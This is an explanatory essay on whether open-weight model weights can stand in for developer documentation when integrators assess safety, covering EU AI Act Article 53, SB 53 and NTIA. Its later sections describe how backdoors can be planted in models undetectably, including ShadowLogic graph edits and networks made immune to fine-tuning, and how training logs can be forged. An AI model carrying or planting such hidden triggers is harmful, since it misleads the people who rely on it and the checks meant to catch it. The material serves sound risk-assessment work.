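# Can Published Model Weights Replace Documentation in Downstream Safety Assessment?

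## What an open-weight release contains and what an integrator must assess

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer publishes anything else. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its architecture they determine its outputs. Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models are well-known examples. The main place to find open-weight models is Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts more than two million models.

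An integrator is a company or person who builds a product or service on a model that someone else trained. Before launch, the integrator has to judge what could go wrong with the product. The natural source for this is the developer's documentation, which covers the model's data, training, ancestry, evaluations, limits and terms of use. Many developers of open-weight models publish only sparse documentation, but the integrator has the entire model on its own disk, unlike a customer of a closed service such as ChatGPT. Whether access to the model can make up for missing documentation is both a practical and a legal question. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the European Union's AI Act generally excuses developers who use a free and open-source licence from providing documentation to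 the companies that build on their models.

### What is in the download

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. According to *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a post on a technical blog, a typical folder holds a README file that serves as the model card, a configuration file (config.json), several tokenizer files, and the weights, which are split across numbered files because of their size. The tokenizer cuts text into the units the model works on. Some folders also hold custom Python code.

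The architecture is the plan for calculating with the weights. It specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. Software implements this plan, using dimensions from config.json. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file for a small chatbot, rockchatbot. The file lists 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 768 numbers to represent each token. From those figures, the loading software can work out that one table in the weights must have 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million numbers. It builds an empty network of the right shape, then fills in the weights. If config.json is missing, loading often fails, even when nothing is wrong with the weights.

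The same file lists microsoft/DialoGPT-small, the model from which rockchatbot derives. This is a useful clue to ancestry, but it is text stored alongside the weights, so anyone who uploads a copy can edit or delete it.

Even together, the weights and the configuration do not fully determine what the model computes. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* points out that the names attached to the tables of numbers are only conventions until some code interprets them. The integrator therefore also depends on code, either a standard library or the custom files in the folder, and running code from an unknown source is risky. Loading weights from an unknown source can be risky too, because files in the older pickle format can run code as they load. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, describes the newer safetensors format as designed to avoid that risk.

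Once the files are on its own machines, the integrator can run the model without sending anybody's data to the developer and query it as often as its hardware permits. It can inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input. It can also fine-tune the model, which means changing the weights by training it further on the integrator's own examples. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said in a 2024 report that customising a model this way takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch.

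NTIA observed that a developer can neither withdraw released weights nor see what people do with them. The model an integrator tested in March is still the same model in September, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts such version-locked copies among the advantages of open weights for repeatable testing. But a developer that discovers a fault cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

### Open-weight and open-source

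An "open-source" model must meet much greater requirements than an "open-weight" one, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open language models, uses "open-weight" for any weights available on Hugging Face, regardless of the licence or how much information comes with them.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source system, which requires access to the materials needed to modify it. These are the parameters (including the weights), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data information must describe all the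 data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The same requirements apply to weights released on their own, so a developer who publishes only weights cannot properly call them open-source weights.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release all their training data. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives medical records as an example of data that a developer may keep private while describing it in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients' records. Some critics wanted full release, but the Initiative replied that this would limit open-source AI to a small niche of models that can be trained on open data alone. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia,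 OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

Integrators mostly encounter the less documented kind of release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, which together account for about half of all downloads. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025, when models with undisclosed data first overtook them. Downloads are an imperfect proxy for use. The count can also overstate the open-source share, because it is based on data disclosure, while the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires training code.

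### The records a developer could supply

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides a complete release into 16 components, one of which is the model's parameters. Much of the rest is code, data or documentation. Seven kinds of record matter most to an integrator.

The best-known document is the model card, which is published with a model and describes its purpose, training, performance and limits. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site. A data description, sometimes called a datasheet or data card, covers where the training data came from, how the developer collected it and what they removed. A developer can publish this description while keeping the data private. The training record covers the code, settings and sequence of training stages, including any meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

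A model's ancestry is the list of earlier models it descends from. A model can descend from another by fine-tuning, by merging (averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models) or by distillation (training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one). An evaluation record describes a test and gives its questions, settings, model version and results. A score alone in a model card is not enough to rerun the test. The licence sets the legal terms, and some developers attach a separate acceptable use policy that rules out particular applications. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components. Software companies already produce these, called SBOMs, and the AI version, the AIBOM, also covers models, datasets and their origins.

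In practice these overlap. A long model card may contain most of the others, and a short one may contain none.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result) and the ability to fine-tune.

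A tester with black-box access can run test questions and try to provoke bad answers by hand, but a finite number of queries can't rule out failures. With white-box access, the tester can also use gradients to find inputs that make the model fail, look for internal signs that it represents a particular concept, and fine-tune it to see whether it has dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper calls these methods imperfect and says that interpreting a model's internals is still an active area of research.

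Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to the developer's records, including documentation, training data, source code, deployment details and findings from internal tests. These records concern how the model was made, and a tester can have all the weights without having any of them. Their chart of which techniques need which access marks examination of the data and of the developer's methods as impossible with white-box access alone. They also explain why the records matter even to a well-equipped tester. If the developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to rate answers, that suggests which biases to test for. If the developer has already tested for one hazard, outsiders can spend their effort on another. And researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that had previously gone unnoticed.

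Definitions of white-box access differ. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, though it too says that the training data is usually unavailable. The chart in the 2024 audit paper is a classification and isn't based on an experiment. It rules out reading the data directly but leaves open whether researchers could infer some of the same facts through a clever enough analysis of the weights, which they can test.

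### An example: a benefits-advice assistant

Suppose a firm wants to offer an assistant that tells people which public benefits they may be able to claim. On Hugging Face, it finds a model that a third party made by fine-tuning a well-known open-weight model on conversations about welfare and housing. The original developer published a model card with its weights, but the third party published only a few lines of text with the new ones.

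Chains like this are normal. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces one family from IBM's Granite 3.1 through five generations and 147 models. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that long chains give any single participant a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and make it harder to establish who is accountable.

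The firm has seven questions to answer before members of the public rely on its assistant.

1. How does the model perform on this task? Researchers have built tests for it: *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduced BeNYfits, in which a model questions a user and then decides whether that user qualifies for a benefit. The firm has to test the exact model it will deploy. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), every leading model put through the English-language rules for UK naturalisation scored 100%, while the small GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. Those are closed models and immigration rules, but a smaller or altered relative of a good model could fail at benefits in the same way. The builders of *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, chose not to rely on GPT-4 for eligibility at all. They had it extract facts such as age and income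 and passed those to hand-written formulas.

2. What did the developers train it on? The answer covers two sets of data, the original developer's and the third party's. Either could contain repealed benefit rules, another country's rules, or real claimants' personal details.

3. Which models does it descend from? Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train on text that other models generated and do not disclose it, so nobody downstream can tell where a model's habits of refusal or its moral framing came from. Ajibode and colleagues found that uploaders to Hugging Face had left more than half of the fields for licence and method of derivation empty.

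4. Does it hide planted behaviour? A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A model with one could give sound advice in every test and then steer claimants to a fraudulent website whenever a certain phrase came up.

5. Can the firm trust the published scores? If test questions were among the training data, the scores are too high. They may also belong to the original model, before the third party changed it.

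6. Is the file the one the developer released? Anyone can re-upload a model under a similar name, and copies also travel by file-sharing networks. The relevant record is provenance: where the file came from and who changed it.

7. Which terms apply? DeepSeek's distilled models, according to Chae and colleagues, fall under both the permissive MIT licence and the licences of the models they started from. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to fine-tune, sometimes in departure from the parent's terms. The third party's "free for any use" may not have been the third party's to grant.

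### When weights can replace a record

Weights can replace documentation only if the integrator can recover the same information from them, can do so with the resources it has, and can trust the result enough to act on it. Any of these conditions can fail on its own.

A firm that runs 2,000 realistic benefits questions through the model learns more about its accuracy on benefits than it would from any general evaluation record. Training data is harder to assess this way. If the model reproduces a page of an old benefits handbook word for word, the page was very probably in the data, but the firm still doesn't have a list of what the data contained. The licence is a grant of permission by a person or company, so the firm cannot obtain it by measuring the weights.

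The cost of running open-weight models varies widely. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that many people may still be unable to use a model that is available. At the paper's early-2025 prices, the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000 at reduced precision and $300,000 at the original precision, excluding servers. A model with 8 billion parameters could run on a personal computer. Renting processors lowers the upfront cost of using large models, but an integrator still needs staff who can do more with a model than query it.

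How much confidence the firm needs in a scan depends on what it will do with the result. Suppose a scanner catches nine in ten backdoored models and wrongly flags one clean model in twenty, and one model in a hundred has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, the scanner flags 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so a flagged model has only about a 15% chance of having a backdoor. That is reason enough to drop the model if the firm has ten similar ones to choose from, but it is a poor basis for publicly accusing the third party of sabotage. A clean result cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, provided the scanner performs as well on new kinds of backdoor as on the ones its makers tried.

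The documentation also needs scrutiny. Chae and colleagues concede that developers have an incentive to describe their own models favourably, and a model card can be incomplete or wrong. An integrator who doubts a published score can sometimes use the weights to check it, which is easier than reconstructing documentation the developer never wrote.

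## How laws and standards treat published weights

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest legal case of published weights replacing documentation. It requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on those models, but exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights and certain other information under a free licence.

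The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many kinds of product. Nobody can check that quickly, so the European Commission uses training compute, the total amount of calculation in training, as a rough test. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplications. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of this part of the Act on them.

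A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore have used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the threshold. The rules therefore reach well below the largest systems. For free and open-source components that are not general-purpose models, EU legislators only encourage documentation such as model cards and data sheets, as the European Commission's *Recital 89* page shows. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the reasons for it.)

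### The duties in Article 53

The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and the provider is the developer who uploaded it, not the repository's host.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Point (a) of the first paragraph requires technical documentation that covers the model's training and testing process and the results of its evaluation. The developer must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement unit) or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include the main design choices, the source and filtering of the data, and the computing power and energy used in training.

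Point (b) concerns integrators, which the Act calls downstream providers. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, they need to understand a model well to build it into a product and to meet their own legal duties. The developer must therefore give them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture and licence, the technical means of integrating it, and the type, origin and curation of the data used to train and test it.

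Suppliers must include evaluation results in their documentation for regulators, but Annex XII, which lists what they must tell integrators, requires neither those results nor the model's ancestry. A customer of a closed supplier could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without the results, but the supplier could reply that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets. So even without the exemption, these duties would not give an integrator everything it needs.

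Points (c) and (d) apply to open and closed models alike. The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training.

### What the exemption removes, and on what conditions

Article 53(2) waives points (a) and (b) for a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights and information on its architecture and usage are public. Article 54 similarly exempts developers of these models from appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU.

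To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish more than the weights. The Commission's guidelines require usage information to cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. An exempt developer must therefore still publish something like a short model card. But the guidelines do not require the developer to explain how it established those capabilities and limitations, so the card could state that the model "may make mistakes in languages other than English" without any test results to support the claim.

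The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama 3.1 licence does at 700 million monthly users. Developers may place proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. They may sell optional support but not access to the model itself.

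Because of the exemption, an integrator has a stronger claim to documentation when the model's licence is more restrictive. Many popular models have licences that could qualify for the exemption. Chae and colleagues found permissive open-source licences on 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Some of those models will be too small to count as general-purpose, so Article 53 does not apply to them at all.

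### Why some duties remain

The guidelines quote two reasons from Recital 102 for the exemption. The first is that openly licensed models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that models with public weights, architecture and usage information "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness". This second reason is a presumption, and the recital cites no evidence that people who download a model can learn from it what the missing documents would have contained.

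The legislators rejected the presumption for training data. They wrote that publishing a model openly "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about its data or about how the developer complied with copyright law (European Commission, *Recital 104*), so the copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. The weights do not reveal the developer's tests either, yet the exemption covers those. A possible defence of this difference is that an outsider with the weights can run new tests, whereas nobody outside the company can reassemble the original data.

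The public summary follows a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Developers use it to list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The benefits-advice firm might learn from such a summary that a government website was among the sources, but it would probably not learn which year's benefit rules the developer had copied.

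Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model above would need about 14 times as much training compute to reach that threshold. A 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would exceed it, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

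Recital 104 states that transparency and an open licence are not a sufficient reason to excuse these developers, but it does not explain why. The reason may be their additional duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Publishing the weights lets other people look for risks but does not mean anyone has done so.

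### What the benefits-advice firm could demand

Suppose the firm sells its assistant in the EU and is choosing between a closed model and an exempt open-weight one, neither with systemic risk. It could expect the following from each developer under the Act.

| Information | Closed model | Exempt open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of product | Developer must provide it | Public notes must cover capabilities and limitations |
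| Architecture | Developer must provide it | Public |
| Acceptable use policy and release date | Developer must provide them | No duty |
| Type, origin and curation of training and test data | Developer must provide it | No duty beyond the public summary |
| Summary of training content | Public | Public |
| Training process and evaluation results | Developer must document them for regulators | No duty to document them |
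| Weights | No duty | Public |

The firm could ask the closed model's developer how it had curated its data and whether the sources included official guidance on benefits. If the firm used the open model instead, it could run all 2,000 of its benefits questions on a copy that will never change, but it would have to rely on the developer's goodwill for further answers about the data.

The model the firm found is a third party's fine-tune, which puts the firm in an even weaker position. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of conversations about welfare and housing would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of that threshold. The third party would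 not have to give the firm any documentation or publish a summary of the conversations. If it exceeded the threshold, its duties would cover only its own changes.

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. But small changes can matter a great deal to an integrator. Training on a few thousand conversations containing repealed rules might be enough to make the assistant give wrong advice, and no one could tell this from the amount of compute used.

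If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution, and a firm builds that model into a product it sells in the EU, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. The firm could then have to document training that another company carried out and never described.

A supplier's exemption does not reduce the firm's own duties. A private advice service may not count as high-risk under the Act, but a system that assesses people's eligibility for essential benefits on behalf of a public authority generally does. If the firm's product were high-risk, the firm would have to manage risks and write technical documentation for the whole product. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

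### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The law firm Sorainen reports that the package postponed certain rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to the open-source exemption in Article 53(2).

Developers have had to comply with Article 53 since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. It can now request information, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A firm that chooses an older closed model today may therefore find that the model's documentation isn't ready.

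The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the Office expected companies to have checked by then whether the rules covered them and to have drafted the necessary documents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported questions about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Commission has not published the full list, so it is unclear how many recipients develop open-weight models.

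In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, such as compute and evaluation results. They object that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. Self-reporting also limits what an integrator gains from a closed supplier's documents, because the integrator has no weights to check them against.

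Integrators can enforce their rights only indirectly. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report a developer that has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons and identify the integrator. The benefits-advice firm could use the channel if a closed supplier refused to provide the Annex XII information. If the developer were exempt, the firm could complain about a missing training summary but not about a missing evaluation record. It could also argue that the licence or the usage notes fail the conditions for exemption.

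### California and the US federal government

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chae and colleagues compare this with the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. The EU's Article 53 applies from about 10²³, a thousandth of California's threshold.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The largest developers must also publish their approach to catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it. Compute from later training counts towards the total, as Huxiu notes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training in stages. The law is of little use to the benefits-advice firm. Training its 8-billion-parameter model took less than a hundredth of the compute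 that would trigger SB 53, and the required reports deal mainly with catastrophes such as attacks on infrastructure, not with wrong answers about housing support.

In 2024, NTIA considered whether the federal government should restrict the publication of weights for powerful models. Its report, written under an executive order that President Trump revoked the following January, advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the additional risk that public weights create compared with closed models and with existing technologies such as search engines.

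NTIA's report does not support the idea that published weights can replace documentation. It treats weights, code, data and documentation as things a developer can publish separately, and observes that even the developer of a closed model can be transparent by documenting it well. It also warns that evidence of a model's dangers may emerge only after release.

Since then, federal debate has remained focused on access. In July 2026, most of the AI industry opposed possible limits on open-weight models in a letter organised by Nvidia (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). A planned pre-release government review would cover only closed models, according to Digital Journal's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Other rules, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and US procurement requirements, address the subject through lists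 of software components.

### The argument over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption can point out that publishing a model is a form of transparency that is hard to fake. The developer of a closed model can write a flattering account of it, which customers will have limited means of checking. In its 2024 response to NTIA's call for comments, Hugging Face noted that developers' own evaluations may understate a model's harms even when nobody intends to mislead. Some tests, including those for memorised training text and for test questions in the training data, also need more access than closed services reliably offer. The developer of a closed service can change the model after an outsider has tested it.

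The second argument for the exemptions is about cost. A small team that gives a model away earns nothing from the download and may have no compliance staff. If the law requires one file for regulators and another for integrators, the team may decide not to publish, leaving integrators with neither weights nor documents. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions as recognition of what open source contributes, but adds that they "are not blank cheques".

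The compute thresholds already protect most small developers, which weakens the cost argument. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for training, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, 10²³ operations take about 69,000 hours, or roughly $140,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Hobbyists rarely spend that much, and fine-tuners almost never reach a third of the original compute. The exemption matters most to organisations with large budgets, and it applies to companies of any size. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, and most of those Qwen models used the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

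The main objection is that weights do not show what data the model was trained on or how it was tested. An exempt developer need not write an evaluation record even for regulators, so the Commission may have no record to request when a problem appears. The consultancy inno3's *Open source and AI* criticises the Act's definition of open source because the definition does not guarantee access to the training data or that the model can be reproduced in practice. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. The Commission's later guidelines on licences deal with much of the open washing problem but not with the lack of guarantees on data access and reproducibility.

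Hugging Face does not regard weights as sufficient, although its business depends on people sharing them. It told NTIA that the benefits of openness depend on transparency about "not just the model weights" but also the datasets, development conditions and deployment infrastructure. It recommended judging a model's openness by its data and its training and deployment mechanisms as well as by the trained model. When deciding whether a model may stay on its site, it also considers the design process and the choice of data, because evaluations alone can miss how people will use the model.

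On balance, there is a stronger case for reducing the paperwork than for removing it. The developer of a general-purpose model already knows what data it used and which tests it ran. Writing that down once takes far less work than having every integrator try to figure it out. Chae and colleagues argue for a baseline of disclosure that applies to every developer, however popular its models are. A short version of the Annex XII list, with test results added, would meet most of the benefits-advice firm's needs without requiring the full file for regulators.

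The Open Source Initiative drew a similar objection when it decided to accept a description of the training data in place of the data itself. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on its forum about a late draft, argues that users therefore cannot trust models from little-known developers. Businesses can rely on Meta's or Mistral's reputation, and on many other users to notice certain faults, but they have neither safeguard with a model from an unknown developer. The post compares such models to old freeware programs that people ran without seeing the source code.

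The comparison fits the benefits-advice firm well, since a little-known third party fine-tuned its model. But access to the training data would not remove every risk the post describes. For example, a technique called ShadowLogic plants a backdoor by altering the model's computational graph, the stored plan of its calculations. An attacker can do this after training, so the training data would contain no trace of it.

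## Theoretical limits on what weights can prove

The AI Act's exemption presumes that published weights make a model transparent. The tools for reading weights keep improving, so how much people can learn from them is partly an empirical question. But computer scientists have proved that no practical tool can reveal everything about a model. Different training data can produce the same weights, and a dishonest developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Both results rest on assumptions that many real models don't meet.

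### Different data, same weights

A model with a single weight can learn the average of its training examples. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway to that average. If the examples are 1 and 3, the weight goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and ends at 2. If the examples are 2 and 2, it takes the same steps. Nobody could tell which pair the developer used, even from a record of the weight at every step. The final weight does rule out some pairs, such as 5 and 7.

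Large models have many more weights, but they are also trained on far more data. The 8-billion-parameter model from the previous section takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Its 15 trillion tokens of training text, at about 17 bits each, would fill 32 terabytes, 2,000 times as much. Text compresses well, but not 2,000-fold, so there are still far more possible datasets of that size than possible settings of the weights, and many datasets must lead to the same model.

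This counting argument doesn't show whether a developer could find a second dataset that fits. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied that question because of data protection law. People in the EU can ask a company to erase their personal data, and a company that trained a model on the data may need to show that the model has "unlearned" it. One possible proof is a training log, which holds checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the batch of examples used in each step. A verifier repeats a step and checks that the result is within a small distance, ε, of the next checkpoint, to allow for differences in how computers round numbers.

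A developer can forge such a log by keeping the checkpoints and swapping the examples. This works because the usual training method averages over a batch, as in the toy case. Let σ² be the variance of the update that a single example produces, and b the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a batch's update lies ε or more from the typical update is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. If the updates from two batches both lie within ε of the typical update, they lie within 2ε of each other, so a verifier who tolerates an error of 2ε would accept either batch.

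Thudi and colleagues used this to prove a general theorem. Suppose a developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples from a source that practically never repeats one. Then, for almost every dataset and any tolerance above zero, the developer can enlarge the dataset so that a completely different dataset could also have produced its training log, within that tolerance.

They also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To hide the use of one image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was around 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the replacements from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. They describe these as initial results and accept that a stricter verifier might catch the forgeries.

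The theorem does not show that a model trained on hateful text could equally have come from cookery books, because the replacement examples come from the same source as the originals. An integrator may therefore learn a good deal from the weights about the kind of data a developer used, but remain uncertain about the particular documents. If the third party promised to remove real claimants' details from its welfare conversations, the benefits-advice firm could not confirm from the weights that it had done so. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model.

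### Why membership inference is not proof

Sometimes an integrator wants to know whether the third party trained on a particular document, such as an old benefits handbook. Membership inference is a family of methods for guessing this. Most of them use the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A very low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a guess can't serve as proof because nobody can establish its false positive rate, which here is the chance that the method would point to the handbook if the developer had left it out. To measure this rate, a tester would train many copies of the model without the handbook and count how many still predicted it well. The tester would need the rest of the training data, the exact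 training procedure and enough money to train the model repeatedly.

Testing the method on other texts does not establish its false alarm rate for the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that never saw the disputed text but, through randomness in training, has a 50% chance of a low loss on it. The model has a high loss on every other unseen text. A tester who tries thousands of those other texts gets no false alarms and reports a rate of zero, although the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

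Tests used in practice also have simpler faults. Testers often compare suspected training texts with texts written after training ended, but the newer texts mention newer events, so the method may only be separating old from new. Others compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, which fails because people quote and paraphrase what they read, and the developer may have collected those quotations and paraphrases instead of the original. Charities and advice websites, for example, would have repeated much of the benefits handbook. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these methods frequently mistake close neighbours of a training example for the example itself.

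Even with the weights, the firm could not repeat the third party's fine-tuning, because it lacks the conversations used for training. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take one H100 processor a little over three hours and cost about $7, so the firm could afford to run it many times if it had the data.

There are sound ways to prove that a text was in the training data. Suppose a benefits agency adds a random nine-digit number to each page it publishes. If the agency later ranks all billion possible numbers by the model's loss and a page's real number is among the lowest 1,000, the false positive rate is at most one in a million. This holds for any model, provided the agency chose the number at random and the choice did not influence a model trained without the page. Watermarks, which are hidden random patterns in a text, work on the same principle. Both methods require the owner of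 the text to act before the developer collects it, so they do not help an integrator that arrives later.

An integrator can still try extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof that the passage was in the training data, on the assumption that a model would almost never produce it by chance. Failure to extract a text doesn't show that the developer left it out. Their standard of proof is that of a court, and a firm choosing between models doesn't need to meet it.

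### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer that goes beyond hiding its training data and sabotages the model itself. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company could plant a backdoor and then sell customers advice on tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. A model that decides who qualifies for a benefit could be exploited in the same way.

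A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the sabotaged model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, n, such as n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ.

Their black-box theorem covers testers who can only query the model. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, any method of training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can be altered to plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries. An integrator with the weights has a better chance of detecting it, because the backdoor used in the proof is not designed to be hidden from someone who inspects them. But the integrator still could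 not efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor, and so might see something suspicious in the weights without ever being able to demonstrate what it does.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. A tester with all the weights and the training data still cannot efficiently detect the backdoor in these networks. The developer changes only the random numbers and can still run the agreed training method on the agreed data, so publishing all the data and code would not expose the backdoor either.

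Modern language models have dozens of layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training. The theorem does not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in a Llama or Qwen model from a tester who has the weights.

Fine-tuning is not a reliable fix. The same paper proves that a developer can convert any network into a slightly larger one that behaves identically and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. An integrator who tried to fine-tune the model would easily notice, though, because the training would have no effect.

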